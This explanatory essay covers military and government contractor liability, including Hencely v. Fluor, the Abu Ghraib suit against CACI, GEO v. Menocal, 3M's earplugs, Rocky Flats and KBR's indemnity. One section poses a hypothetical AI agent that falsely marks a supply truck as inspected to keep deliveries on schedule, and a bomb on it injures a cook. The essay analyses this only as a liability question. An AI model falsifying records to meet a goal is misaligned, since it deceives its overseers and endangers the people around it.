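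The trial judge in *Saleh* had used a narrower test, which protected a contractor only if the military had exclusive operational control of its employees. Titan met this test, but CACI did not, partly because its site manager could forbid interrogations that violated the company's ethics policy. Perversely, a company could lose its protection by keeping the power to stop abuse. Silberman's test removed that penalty, but it also protected a company that had the power and never used it. The Fourth Circuit applied that test to Fluor and protected a contractor accused of breaking the military's instructions. In a war zone, d, the chance that no defense defeats a claim, had fallen close to zero for both careful and careless contractors.

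### What the Supreme Court decided

On April 22, 2026, the Supreme Court rejected battlefield preemption, six to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that no statute or constitutional provision expressly barred Hencely's suit, and that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed it to do what the plaintiff challenges. He compared Fluor's contract to Scalia's air conditioner example. The Army required Fluor to hire Afghans and run logistics but not to leave Nayeb unsupervised, so the company could have obeyed both the Army and South Carolina law.

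Thomas added that Congress knows how to protect contractors when it wants to, as it has for those that carry out atomic weapons tests. Fluor also had notice, because in 2008 the Defense Department told contractors not to expect the government's sovereignty to protect them from liability to third parties for their own actions.

The Court held that federal law does not preempt state tort claims over conduct the government neither ordered nor authorized. It sent the case back without deciding whether Fluor was negligent, and it assumed, as the Fourth Circuit had, that Fluor's conduct was unauthorized. It also did not decide whether the federal interest in battlefield decisions can ever displace state tort law. Thomas wrote that if it can, it does so only when the contractor's act can reasonably be considered the military's own conduct or decision and state law conflicts with that decision. He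 did not need to say how specific an authorization must be, because Fluor had allegedly done the opposite of what the Army required.

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and by Justice Kavanaugh, who had been on the *Saleh* panel, dissented on constitutional grounds. The Constitution gives Congress and the president the power to wage war and denies it to the US states. In Alito's view, the states therefore cannot apply their tort law to claims bound up with decisions about how to fight a war, even if the contractor could have complied with both sets of duties. He expected Fluor to blame the military, which would be absent from the trial. Lawyers might then question the commanders who let a former Taliban member onto the base, and jurors might have to judge that decision.

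Thomas's test does not fully resolve this, because a claim about Fluor's supervision can still lead to a trial about the Army's screening. But Fluor's choice of defense is a weak reason to deny Hencely a trial. Courts can limit what the parties may demand from the military, and Congress can legislate if that fails.

Alito also pointed out that Fluor might have to pay all of Hencely's compensatory damages even if the Army shared the blame, because South Carolina law can make each wrongdoer liable for the whole loss and the Army is immune. That may be unfair to Fluor, but it doesn't distort the company's incentive to supervise. A proper escort might have prevented the entire attack, so Fluor should weigh the whole loss against the cost of the escort. Liability gives the Army no similar incentive to screen workers better.

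### The verdict against CACI

Foreign victims have faced more obstacles than Hencely did. Four Iraqis held at Abu Ghraib sued CACI in 2008, and three of them eventually reached a jury. They argued that CACI's interrogators had conspired with military police, telling them to "soften up" detainees before questioning, but did not accuse the interrogators of beating them. The abuse included sexual assault, attacks by dogs and prolonged stress positions. According to the Fourth Circuit's March 2026 opinion in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology, Incorporated*, the company's headquarters received reports of abuse in October 2003 and did nothing to stop it.

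During the case, the men dropped their state tort claims and relied instead on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in federal court over torts that violate international law. The Fourth Circuit held that battlefield preemption did not apply to these claims because they were federal. The men also had to connect the abuse to the United States. They showed that the United States had controlled the prison and that CACI, operating from Virginia, had hired the interrogators. And they had to prove that the treatment was plainly unlawful, because the court would not review harsh methods that the military could lawfully have chosen.

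CACI argued that it shared the government's immunity. The court replied that CACI had not tried to show that the government authorized the specific acts at issue. After a first jury deadlocked, a second jury in November 2024 awarded each man $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, for a total of $42 million.

The Fourth Circuit upheld the verdict by two votes to one in March 2026. In June the Supreme Court held in *Cisco Systems v. Doe* that courts may not create new claims under the statute. *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (Transnational Litigation Blog, 2026) explains that the decision left in place only the assumption that people can sue over three offenses familiar in the eighteenth century: piracy, violations of safe conduct and infringements of ambassadors' rights. The plaintiffs argued that their claims resembled piracy. The Fourth Circuit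 disagreed in its August 28 order in *Al Shimari*, reversed the judgment and ordered the trial court to dismiss the case. On November 30 the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to restore the verdict, according to *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict* (Center for Constitutional Rights, 2026).

A foreigner injured by a contractor today would therefore probably have to sue under the tort law of a US state or of the country where the injury happened. *Hencely* makes that easier than it was when the Abu Ghraib plaintiffs dropped their state-law claims. The contractor may be the only defendant worth suing, because the FTCA excludes claims against the US government that arise in a foreign country. The Army runs an administrative program for foreign claims, but the one payment recorded in *Saleh* was $5,000, to a man Army investigators did not believe had been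 abused.

### Yearsley and the detainees in Colorado

The *Yearsley* defense is older than *Boyle* and applies to work rather than designs. In the 1930s a company built dikes in the Missouri River for the federal government, and the redirected water washed away almost 100 acres of the Yearsley family's farm. The Supreme Court ruled for the company in 1940 because the government had the power to authorize the work and the company had done only what the government asked. A contractor loses this protection if it goes beyond its instructions, or if the government had no power to give them.

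The Supreme Court's decision in *GEO Group, Inc. v. Menocal* (2026) concerned a detention center that GEO, a private prison company, ran for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) in Aurora, Colorado. GEO made detainees clean the common areas without pay, and those who refused risked up to 72 hours in solitary confinement. Under a separate program, GEO paid detainees $1 a day for work such as cooking and laundry. Alejandro Menocal, a former detainee, sued in 2014 on behalf of all the detainees. He argued that the cleaning policy broke a federal ban on forced labor and that the $1 program unjustly enriched GEO under Colorado law.

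GEO replied that its contract authorized both policies. In 2022 the trial judge found that the contract did not instruct GEO to adopt them and that the company had developed them itself. GEO appealed before trial, but on February 25, 2026, all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that it could not appeal yet.

Federal litigants normally cannot appeal until the trial court has finished with the case. Courts make an exception for some immunities, because a right not to stand trial is lost once the trial is held. The Supreme Court, in an opinion by Justice Elena Kagan, held that Yearsley gives contractors no such right. Yearsley protects a contractor only if the contractor followed a lawful instruction, so a contractor that invokes it is arguing that it did nothing wrong, and an appeals court can still accept that argument after a verdict. Kagan added that the government's immunity does not pass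 to those who act in its name.

### Why the timing of an appeal matters

Illinois Lawyer Now's *When Can a Defendant Immediately Appeal a Denied Defense in Federal* (2026) argues that the *GEO* ruling matters most for its effect on litigation leverage. Suppose a trial judge rejects a contractor's Yearsley defense, and an appeals court has an even chance of accepting it. A trial would cost the contractor $5 million, with an even chance of a $40 million verdict, while an appeal would cost $500,000.

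If the contractor can appeal first, it pays $500,000 for the appeal and then has a 50 percent chance of facing a trial that costs it $25 million on average, counting legal fees, so its expected cost is $13 million. If it has to wait, it pays $5 million for the trial and then has a 50 percent chance of losing and needing an appeal that costs $20.5 million on average, counting the risk of having to pay the verdict, so its expected cost is $15.25 million. Having to wait therefore raises the most it would rationally pay to settle by $2.25 million, even though the appeals court is just as likely to accept its defense.

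The example leaves out delay, which may matter more. An early appeal can pause a case while witnesses forget and the plaintiffs' lawyers go unpaid. Menocal's case was still awaiting trial 12 years after he filed it. A contractor that must go to trial before appealing also has to hand over internal documents, which may damage its reputation even if it wins. *GEO* therefore raises q, the chance that a victim can sue and prove the case, by making it easier to keep a suit going. Contractors can still win before trial if the judge accepts their defense, and a judge can allow an early appeal, as the trial judge in *Saleh* did for CACI.

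### Getting the order in writing

After *Hencely*, a service contractor is safest when it can produce a government instruction covering the conduct that caused the harm. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported within a week of the decision that contractors were likely to reconsider risk and pricing. Some will ask for higher prices or indemnities, but a written order may cost them less than either.

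Suppose escorting workers around a base costs a contractor $2 million a year and prevents $3 million of expected harm. With a liability share of 0.8, the escorts save the contractor $2.4 million in expected liability, so it pays for them. It then offers the Army a $1 million discount in exchange for a written order to use a sign-out sheet instead. If the order defeats any later claim, the contractor saves $2 million on escorts and gives up $1 million in price, the Army saves $1 million, and people on the base bear an extra $3 million of expected harm.

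The order may lead the Army to take over responsibility for safety, or it may only shift the blame, depending on who signs it and what that person knows. A commander who had studied earlier attacks might refuse the discount, while a contracting officer who has never visited the gate may see only the saving. The Army would bear part of the harm if the victims were soldiers, but much less if most were Afghan workers. The FTCA's exceptions would also make it hard for the victims to sue the Army over a bad order. If the person signing sees only the saving and the Army would bear little of the harm, the order removes the contractor's reason to be careful without giving the Army one.

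Some orders rightly leave a decision to the government rather than the contractor. Military leaders had strategic reasons for hiring Afghans, including former Taliban members, and Fluor could not have weighed those reasons for them. A claim that Fluor should have refused to hire anyone like Nayeb would therefore probably fail even under *Hencely*. The claim about escorts is different because Fluor was supposed to provide them and was best placed to notice that it had not.

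Under Yearsley, a written order protects a contractor only if the government had the power to give it and it covers what the contractor actually did. The government had no power to order torture, so no contract could have authorized it at Abu Ghraib. *Hencely* therefore gives contractors a strong reason, which they lacked under battlefield preemption, to obey safety rules the government has already written. It gives them less reason to question a bad rule, because following the rule exactly is usually their best defense.

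### An AI agent that nobody told to skip the inspection

The rule is harder to apply when a contract authorizes an AI system in general terms. Suppose the Army hires a developer to run an overseas base's AI agent, software that carries out tasks with little supervision. The contract authorizes the agent to schedule and dispatch supply trucks and to take other steps needed to keep deliveries on time. When trucks back up at the gate, the agent marks one as inspected, though nobody has inspected it. The truck is carrying a bomb, which injures a local cook. Nobody told the agent to falsify inspection records, and the contract doesn't mention them. The cook sues the developer for failing to test how the agent behaves when deliveries are behind schedule.

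A broad reading of "authorized" protects the developer. The Army bought an autonomous system because it could not specify every decision in advance, and it gave the agent discretion over how to keep deliveries moving. Falsifying the record was one of the steps the agent took to do the job. CACI similarly argued that its contract authorized its work as a whole. If developers were liable for every unforeseen action, they might build agents that constantly stop to ask for permission, even where commanders had decided that speed was worth the risk.

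Read narrowly, Yearsley protects a contractor only if the government authorized the particular conduct that the plaintiff challenges. The Fourth Circuit took this view in a 2014 case about burn pits on military bases, holding that a contractor isn't protected merely because it stays within the "thematic umbrella" of its assigned work. The D.C. Circuit reached a similar result in 2019 after hackers stole personal data from the federal government's personnel office, allegedly with credentials taken from a company that ran background checks for the office. The office had hired the company but had not told it to build a system with security flaws.

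The narrow reading fits *Hencely* better. The Army approved Nayeb for work on the base, but that did not authorize Fluor to leave him unsupervised. Approving an AI agent likewise does not authorize the developer to skip the tests that would have shown how it behaves under pressure. The developer could also have satisfied the contract and the duty of care by supplying an agent that kept trucks moving without falsifying records. Developers can fairly reply that Fluor broke express rules, whereas this contract was silent, and that the Court addressed silence only through its air conditioner example. A later court could try to limit *Hencely* to cases where the contractor broke instructions.

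The two readings lead to different results only when the government has been vague:

| What the Army told the developer | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Keep deliveries on time, with no mention of inspections | No defense | Defense |
| Never release a truck without an inspection | No defense | No defense |
| Release trucks without inspection this week, by order of an officer with authority to do so | Defense | Defense |
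| Use the agent despite a test report showing that it falsifies one inspection in 500 | Probably a defense | Defense |

Under the narrow reading, the cook must still prove that reasonable testing would have revealed the problem and prevented the injury, so the developer is not liable for everything the agent does.

The reading also affects how developers write contracts. Under the broad reading, a developer does best with vague terms, since it can later claim that they covered almost anything. Under the narrow reading, it wants officials to accept specific risks in writing, so it has a reason to find and report them. That is an improvement if the report is short and clear enough for an official to act on, but not much of one if the developer lists 400 possible failures and asks for one signature.

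A developer could also seek authorization one action at a time, by having a soldier approve each step the agent proposes. If the agent proposes releasing a truck without an inspection and a soldier agrees, the release looks like the military's own decision. But a soldier who approves 600 requests in a shift isn't weighing each one, and if the screen shows only "release truck 14", the soldier doesn't know that nobody has inspected it. If courts treated every click as an order, developers would have a reason to add approval buttons whether or not they made the system safer. Courts should instead ask whether the soldier had the information, time and authority to refuse.

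## 3M's military earplugs, a contractor that paid

In 1999 an Army official accepted a new earplug without seeing its design drawings or a noise test of the version he was buying. The maker, Aearo Technologies, ran noise tests on that version after it began selling the earplug to the military, found a problem, and did not disclose the results. 3M bought Aearo in 2008 and agreed in 2023 to pay $6 billion to people who said the earplugs had damaged their hearing.

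### A plug that was too short

The Combat Arms earplug had two ends. The olive end blocked steady noise, and the yellow end held a filter that muffled gunfire but let the wearer hear speech. The filter was invented at a French-German research institute. Aearo made both ends from an earplug it already sold and joined them with a stem.

A July 2020 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida, *In re 3M Combat Arms Earplug Products Liability Litigation*, describes the earplug's history. At a meeting in December 1997, Army officials preferred a two-ended plug to the alternatives because it was easier to hand out and use. Aearo sent samples in March 1998. In April 1999 Doug Ohlin, the civilian who ran the Army's hearing program, wrote that the samples were too long for the standard carrying case and stuck out too far for the combat helmet, which he called "a show stopper".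 Aearo shortened the plug by about 0.18 inches. Ohlin found the new samples acceptable by mid-May, and the first official order for the plugs followed in July.

That November, Aearo realized it had never measured how much noise this version blocked. According to an internal report from July 2000, the company's testers found that the olive end was too short to insert properly, especially in medium and large ear canals. They also found that the flanges on the opposite end could spring back and loosen the plug, often without the wearer noticing. The testers got acceptable results by folding those flanges back first, which was not how Aearo had designed the plug to be worn.

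Nobody outside the company saw the report until a rival earplug maker, Moldex-Metric, sued 3M in 2014 and 3M had to hand it over. 3M withdrew the earplug in 2015. It maintains that the product was safe and effective when used properly.

### What the government recovered

Moldex then sued 3M under the False Claims Act, which lets a whistleblower sue on the government's behalf over false claims for federal money and keep a share of the proceeds. 3M settled in July 2018 for $9.1 million, with no finding of liability. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *3M Company Agrees to Pay $9.1 Million to Resolve Allegations*, Moldex received $1.911 million of that, which left the government about $7.2 million.

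The act lets the government recover three times its own loss, plus penalties. For earplugs, that loss is mainly the price the government paid, which has little to do with the value of a soldier's hearing. The U.S. Army told service members in a notice that none of the money would go to them and that they would have to sue 3M themselves. The Feres rule prevented them from suing the Army.

Service members began suing soon after the 2018 settlement. In April 2019, a panel of federal judges combined about 700 cases before Judge Casey Rodgers in Florida. The number of pending cases later peaked at almost 336,000.

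### Why the contractor defense failed

3M argued that the earplug followed the military's specifications. Rodgers rejected the government contractor defense in July 2020, before any of the test trials. *Boyle* protects the government's interest in getting its contracted work done, and Aearo had designed the earplug without a contract. The Army bought it by purchase order until 2006, and later contracts described the design at most in general terms.

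Rodgers held that even with a contract, the defense would have failed because the Army had not approved a reasonably precise design. Aearo had nearly 30 pages of drawings and measurements but sent none to the Army. 3M's lawyers said the physical samples were "far better" than drawings. Rodgers replied that accepting a sample is not the same as reviewing the choices behind it. Ohlin had asked for a plug that fit the case and the helmet, and Aearo alone had decided how to shorten it.

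The claims about warnings survived too. Two Aearo employees testified that Ohlin had told the company to leave instructions out of bulk boxes because military audiologists would train soldiers in person. Rodgers found that this did not forbid Aearo from warning people that the plug could loosen. The company could have printed a warning on the outside of the box.

In a footnote, Rodgers wrote that the Army perhaps should have examined the design before buying in bulk, but that its failure to do so was no reason to protect Aearo. Under this approach, a supplier benefits from getting its drawings reviewed, which takes little effort, but not from having a careless customer. If Army engineers had studied those 30 pages and approved the shorter stem, 3M would have had a much stronger case on that point. It would still have had to explain why Aearo withheld the test report, since the defense requires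 a supplier to disclose dangers it knows about, but Rodgers never needed to decide that question.

### Sixteen trials and a bankruptcy

The parties held 16 test trials to learn what the claims were worth. *Order Dismissing Bankruptcy Cases* (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Indiana, 2023) reports that service members won ten and 3M won six. The awards ranged from $1.7 million to $77.5 million and totaled nearly $300 million, according to the Star Tribune's *3M loses final bellwether earplug trial with $77M verdict*. Much of that total was punitive damages. In the last trial, the jury awarded James Beal, an Army veteran, $5 million for his hearing loss and tinnitus and $72.5 million in punitive damages.

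3M then tried to move the claims to a different court. In July 2022 Aearo, by then a small subsidiary with about 330 employees, filed for bankruptcy. 3M promised $1 billion for a trust to pay claimants, and more if that ran out. Aearo asked the bankruptcy judge, Jeffrey Graham, to halt the lawsuits against 3M too, but he refused. In June 2023 he dismissed the bankruptcy because Aearo was not in financial trouble. Its sales were growing, it paid its bills on time, and 3M had given it an unlimited promise to cover its liabilities. 3M had paid its shareholders $3.2 billion in dividends the year before and spent $1.4 billion buying back stock.

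Two months later 3M settled for $6.0 billion, to be paid through 2029 as $5.0 billion in cash and $1.0 billion in stock. 3M (2023) put the present value at $5.3 billion. The company again admitted no liability. Claims Journal's *3M Agrees to Pay $6 Billion in Earplug Lawsuit Settlement* (2023) reported nearly 260,000 lawsuits, or about $23,000 per claim on average. More than 99 percent of claimants joined the settlement or had their cases dismissed, according to the legal note in 3M's 2025 annual report, *Note 17. Commitments and Contingencies*, and by September 2025 no cases remained in the federal litigation.

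The settlement was about 660 times what 3M had paid to resolve the government's claim, but it is much harder to tell whether it matched the harm. 3M's consultants had estimated that its liability in a bankruptcy would be about $1 billion, while an expert witness who extrapolated from the test trials put it at $100 billion or more. Nobody had vetted most of the claims. 3M's appeal over the contractor defense was still pending in June 2023, and a win for 3M could have ended the litigation, so the service members had reason to accept less than their injuries were worth.

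3M could afford the settlement because it sells Post-it Notes, Scotch Tape and thousands of other products to private customers. It had bought Aearo, the company that designed the earplug, for about $1.2 billion in 2008, and the settlement was five times that price. If Aearo had stayed independent, most of the bill would probably have gone unpaid. Aearo's old insurance policies provided up to $550 million of coverage, but insurers were disputing what they owed.

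### Could the threat of lawsuits have changed the design?

The case shows that lawsuits can make a military supplier pay, but it is weak evidence that the threat of liability made the supplier more careful. Aearo designed the earplug in 1998 and 1999 and knew of the fitting problem by July 2000. 3M stopped selling it in 2015, and service members began suing in 2018. Their lawsuits could not have caused the withdrawal, although fear of such lawsuits may have contributed.

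Litigation between two competitors did more, since 3M discontinued the earplug immediately after the Moldex case exposed the report. This fits Sharkey's argument that lawsuits reveal dangers regulators have missed. Regulation probably helped too. The report existed because Aearo had tested the plug to obtain a noise reduction rating, which federal rules require on the labels of hearing protectors sold to the public.

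Liability could have changed what Aearo did in 2000, because Aearo controlled the design and knew about the fault. In May of that year, one of its scientists wrote that the plug had "problems unless the user instructions" changed. New instructions would have cost little. But telling the Army might have lost Aearo the sale, and the company had little reason to expect to be caught. Soldiers lose their hearing for many reasons, and the plug loosened without their noticing. Fortune (2023) reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs had 971,990 tinnitus claims in 2012. A veteran with ringing ears would not have suspected an earplug, so a successful lawsuit looked very unlikely.

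Delay further reduced the threat of liability. Suppose Aearo's managers had foreseen in 2000 that claims might wipe out the company in 2023 and cost its owners $1.2 billion. Discounted at 5.6 percent a year, the rate 3M used for the settlement, that loss was equivalent to about $343 million in 2000. If the managers saw a 1 percent chance of it, the expected cost was $3.4 million, which the profits from a long-running military product could easily exceed. At a 10 percent chance, the expected cost was $34 million, and disclosure would have looked much more attractive.

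Even this calculation leaves out the possibility that the owners in 2000 would sell the company before 2023. Aearo's shareholders sold it to 3M in 2008 and kept their $1.2 billion, while 3M's shareholders paid for a design decision made nearly a decade before the purchase. The prospect of a sale can encourage care, because a buyer that finds such a danger will offer less for the company, but only if the buyer knows what to look for. The founders of an AI start-up who hope to sell it within five years are in a similar position to Aearo's old owners.

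Deterrence may work better on the next supplier. After 3M's $6 billion settlement, a company that finds a fault in military equipment has a strong reason to report it. But a company that has not yet looked for faults might decide not to look, since an internal test report did 3M so much damage.

### Evidence from aircraft and implants

One case cannot settle whether liability makes products safer, so economists have looked for changes in the law that allow a comparison. In 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits against the makers of small aircraft once an aircraft was 18 years old. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared the accident records of aircraft before and after this limit took effect for them. The probability of an accident fell by about 13.6 percent, when it should have risen if liability were the main thing keeping old aircraft safe.

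Helland and Tabarrok attribute the fall in accidents to a reduction in moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else will pay for the loss. Once pilots and owners could no longer count on compensation from the manufacturer, they flew less at night, wore seat belts more often and filed more flight plans. Accidents that did not involve mechanical failure, which pilots can do most to prevent, declined notably.

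The study provides much less evidence about how liability affects manufacturers' designs. The aircraft that liability no longer covered were already built, and makers of new ones still faced 18 years of liability. Congress also still allowed suits by people on the ground, who cannot make a flight safer, and by victims of a defect that the manufacturer had hidden from regulators. A similar exemption would probably not have covered Aearo's conduct.

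The result also depends on the user bearing the loss. A private pilot who can't sue the manufacturer has more to lose from a crash. An army that buys earplugs loses no more when its soldiers can't sue, because any compensation from the manufacturer would go to them and the army owes them disability benefits either way. Taking away the soldiers' right to sue would weaken the supplier's incentive without strengthening the army's much. Political pressure on officials is far less direct than a pilot's fear of crashing. Soldiers could take more care in fitting an earplug, but not against a fault they couldn't feel, and someone whom police software wrongly matches to a crime can take no precautions at all.

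Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo's *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022) examines how liability can discourage invention. Around 1990, a company that made jaw implants went bankrupt, and its patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants followed. DuPont won nearly all of its cases, but it and other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Galasso and Luo found that after the lawsuits, patents for implants fell by about 36 percent relative to patents for other medical devices. Suppliers' own patenting of the materials did not change significantly. Patents don't measure safety, so some of the lost implants might have been dangerous, but a drop that large probably included useful ones.

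This supports Scalia's worry in *Boyle* that contractors facing liability will refuse to build what the government wants. A government has more ways to respond than an implant maker had. It can pay a higher price, promise to cover the supplier's losses, or produce the item itself. But the suppliers most likely to leave are those for whom the government is a small customer, as implant makers were for DuPont. A large AI laboratory could give up a defense contract worth 2 percent of its revenue, but a developer that depends on the state could not give up its government work. Heavy liability might then leave the government buying from the firms with the fewest assets to pay a judgment.

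An earlier study by Galasso and Luo, *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), examined the liability of users instead. When US states limited what patients could recover from doctors and hospitals, medical device patents fell by about 14 percent. A likely reason is that doctors with less to fear from lawsuits were less willing to pay for equipment that prevents mistakes. A government agency protected by sovereign immunity has even less to fear from lawsuits, so safer software may do little to help a developer win its business unless officials make safety a condition of the contract.

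## Rocky Flats and KBR in Iraq, where the government covered the contractor

3M had to pay the service members itself. The two companies that had run the Rocky Flats nuclear weapons plant settled with the plant's neighbors for $375 million in 2016 and expected the government to repay all of it. KBR, an engineering company that repaired oil facilities for the Army in Iraq, had a similar promise from the government covering claims by soldiers. The Rocky Flats companies and KBR all faced long lawsuits and large jury verdicts, but losing would have cost them little because r, the share of the bill that the government reimburses, was close to 1.

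### A plutonium plant and its neighbors

Rocky Flats, a plant west of Denver, made plutonium triggers for nuclear warheads. Dow Chemical ran it for the Energy Department and its predecessors from the 1950s until 1975. Rockwell International then ran it until 1989, when federal agents raided the plant and it shut down over safety violations. The cleanup took ten years and cost $7 billion. Most of the site is now a wildlife refuge, but the most contaminated area remains closed to the public.

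In 1990 nearby landowners sued both companies for trespass and nuisance (interfering with someone's use of their land). They alleged that plutonium from the plant had contaminated 30 square miles, according to *Cook v. Rockwell International Corporation*, a summary by their lawyers, Berger Montague. A jury awarded $554 million in February 2006, and in 2008 Judge John Kane entered a judgment of about $925 million. Claims Journal's *Former Rocky Flats Contractors Ordered to Pay $925 Million* (2008) breaks this down into $725 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, for up to 13,000 landowners.

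Two years later, in *Cook v. Rockwell International Corp* (2010), the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, overturned the judgment. The landowners had sued under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear accidents, which requires proof of injury or damage, and the court held that a fall in property values was not enough. In 2015 the same court revived the case in an opinion by Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, holding that landowners who could not prove a federal nuclear claim could still win an ordinary nuisance claim under Colorado law. The companies asked the Supreme Court to review that ruling. A brief described in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Dow Chemical Company v. Cook* supported them on the ground that the ruling upset a balance Congress had struck in the act. The companies dropped the appeal when they settled.

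### Who paid for Rocky Flats

The Associated Press (2016) reported that Rockwell's share of the settlement was $244 million and Dow's was $131 million. Rockwell Automation, a successor company, was responsible for Rockwell's share and also expected full repayment. The Energy Department accepted liability for some of the claims but did not immediately say whether it would pay for everything. Dow later reported that the government had paid Dow's full share in January 2017.

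The government's promise came from the Price-Anderson Act. The Department of Energy's *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (2021) traces the promise to 1957, when Congress first authorized the government to indemnify these contractors against "public liability" for a "nuclear incident". Congress has extended the scheme several times, most recently in 2024, to the end of 2065. The indemnity applies however careless the contractor was. Since 1988 the act has barred punitive damages for a nuclear incident if the government would have to pay them.

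Rockwell did lose some money of its own. In 1992 it pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes at the plant and paid an $18.5 million fine, which the indemnity did not cover. But Rockwell had earned more than that in performance bonuses for running the plant, and those bonuses had depended heavily on meeting production targets. In 1999 a jury also found that Rockwell had made false claims to obtain some of the bonuses while concealing problems with its waste storage. That cost it about $4.2 million after the court tripled the damages.

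Rocky Flats does not prove that the indemnity made the companies careless, because the government protected them throughout and there is no uncovered period to compare. The government also owned the plant, set its production goals and kept much of its work secret. The case does show that a contractor can have less to fear from an indemnified judgment of nearly a billion dollars than from a much smaller criminal fine.

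### Fines in place of liability

In 1988, after the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island (1979) and Chernobyl (1986), Congress expanded the indemnity and made it mandatory for all Energy Department contractors at risk of nuclear liability. In exchange, the law let the department fine them for breaking nuclear-safety rules. One advantage of fines over liability is that the department can impose them after a near miss, when nobody has an injury to sue over.

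The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed the early results in *DOE's Nuclear Safety Enforcement Program Should Be Strengthened* (1999). It found that the department had not begun enforcement until 1996 and had issued only two of 11 planned sets of rules. Contracts generally required compliance in the other nine areas, including training and maintenance, but the department could not fine anyone for violations in those areas.

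From 1996 through 1998 the department brought 33 enforcement actions and assessed about $1.8 million in penalties, or $600,000 a year. The major contractors on GAO's list could earn nearly $400 million in fees in fiscal 1999, so an average year's penalties equaled about 15 cents for every $100 of available fees. At the Savannah River site in South Carolina, Westinghouse failed to evacuate workers after finding radioactivity about 100 times above the level at which work should have stopped. The lapse exposed a worker to plutonium. The department fined Westinghouse $93,750. The company could earn $61.5 million in fees at the site in fiscal 1999.

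The law allowed much larger fines, up to $110,000 per violation per day. A single serious violation lasting three months could have cost a contractor about $10 million, as much as the precaution in the earlier example. The largest penalty the department assessed was $165,000.

About a third of the penalties, $605,000, went unpaid because certain nonprofit contractors, mostly universities running national laboratories, were exempt. When Congress created the exemption in 1988, these contractors were reimbursed only for their costs, and some members feared the contractors would quit rather than risk their own assets. By 1999 nearly all of them could earn fees, which they could have used to pay fines. The University of California, which ran the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, collected 96 percent of its $6.4 million fee for 1998 despite $313,125 in penalties that it did not have to pay. When the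 state of California charged the university more than $88,000 over hazardous-waste violations at two laboratories, the Energy Department reimbursed the university.

GAO (2001) again urged Congress to end the exemption, and Congress did so in 2005. The fines had grown somewhat by 2000. Penalties and related payments that year came to $1,916,250, according to the Department of Energy, about as much as in the first three years combined.

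GAO thought the program was valuable even though it had only four investigators at headquarters. The program's investigators worked separately from the offices that managed the contracts, published their findings and checked that contractors had fixed the problems. But GAO did not measure whether accidents or radiation exposures fell. The program also relied mainly on contractors to report their own violations. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the department's inspector general found possible violations that the contractor had not reported.

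### Soldiers at Qarmat Ali

In March 2003, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq, the Army hired KBR to restore the country's oil industry under a contract worth up to $7 billion. One of the sites was a water treatment plant at Qarmat Ali, near Basra, which supplied water that was injected into oil fields to help bring oil to the surface. The plant had used sodium dichromate powder to prevent corrosion, and some of it had got into the soil. The powder contains hexavalent chromium, which causes cancer. American and British soldiers who guarded the site in 2003 later sued KBR, saying it had negligently exposed them to the powder.

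Twelve members of the Oregon National Guard won at trial against KBR in November 2012. The jury awarded each of them $850,000 in compensation and $6.25 million in punitive damages, or $85.2 million in all. *Jury Awards $85 Million to Iraq Vets* (2012), from the soldiers' lawyers at Doyle Raizner LLP, reports that the jury found KBR had shown "reckless and outrageous indifference" to their safety. The trial judge found that KBR had misrepresented the extent of the risk, according to the Houston Press, but he cut the compensation to $500,000 each to comply with state law, leaving a judgment of $81 million.

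KBR (2015) announced in May that the Ninth Circuit had reversed the judgment because Oregon's federal court had no jurisdiction over KBR for what it had done in Iraq. The appeals court therefore never decided whether the company had been careless. Other soldiers sued in Texas and lost. The trial court there concluded, among other things, that the chemical had injured nobody, the opposite of what the Oregon jury had found, and the Fifth Circuit upheld the decision in 2017. *KBR Wins in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit*, published by KBR's lawyers at Susman Godfrey, cites British military tests from 2003 that put the risk of long-term harm at "extremely low".

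### Public Law 85-804

Even if the Oregon judgment had survived, KBR would probably not have paid it. The lawsuits revealed an indemnity in its contract, part of which the government had classified as secret, according to KBR's complaint in a later case.

The Army could grant the indemnity under Public Law 85-804, a 1958 law that lets the president authorize agencies to disregard ordinary contracting law when national defense requires it. Agencies usually cannot promise money that Congress has not appropriated. In 1971 President Nixon lifted that limit for indemnities against risks that a contract defines as "unusually hazardous or nuclear", so these indemnities can be unlimited.

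A contractor must formally request the indemnity, and a senior official must approve it along with a definition of the risks for that contract. KBR made its request on March 3, 2003. By March 6, Army officials had signed a supporting document in which they acknowledged that KBR would have to make repairs without time to evaluate the situation and that some of its actions might be "less than optimum". The Secretary of the Army approved the indemnity on March 19. The definition of the risks covered fires, explosions, chemical weapons, equipment failure and any sudden or gradual release of toxic substances.

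The clause does not cover losses that insurance pays for, the contractor's insurance deductible or its lost profits. If the contractor later reduces its insurance, the government does not make up the difference. The clause also excludes willful misconduct or bad faith by the contractor's senior managers, but this exclusion applies only to the government's own claims against the contractor and damage to the contractor's property, so claims by injured outsiders remain covered.

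That omission decided KBR's dispute with the Army. In December 2010, KBR asked the Army for help with the lawsuits. The Army refused twice, saying it would stay neutral, and KBR sued the government. In *Kellogg Brown & Root Services, Inc. v. The United States*, Judge Bush (2014) dismissed the case because KBR had not submitted its claim properly. KBR then took a corrected claim, for more than $30 million in legal costs, to the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, which hears disputes over military contracts.

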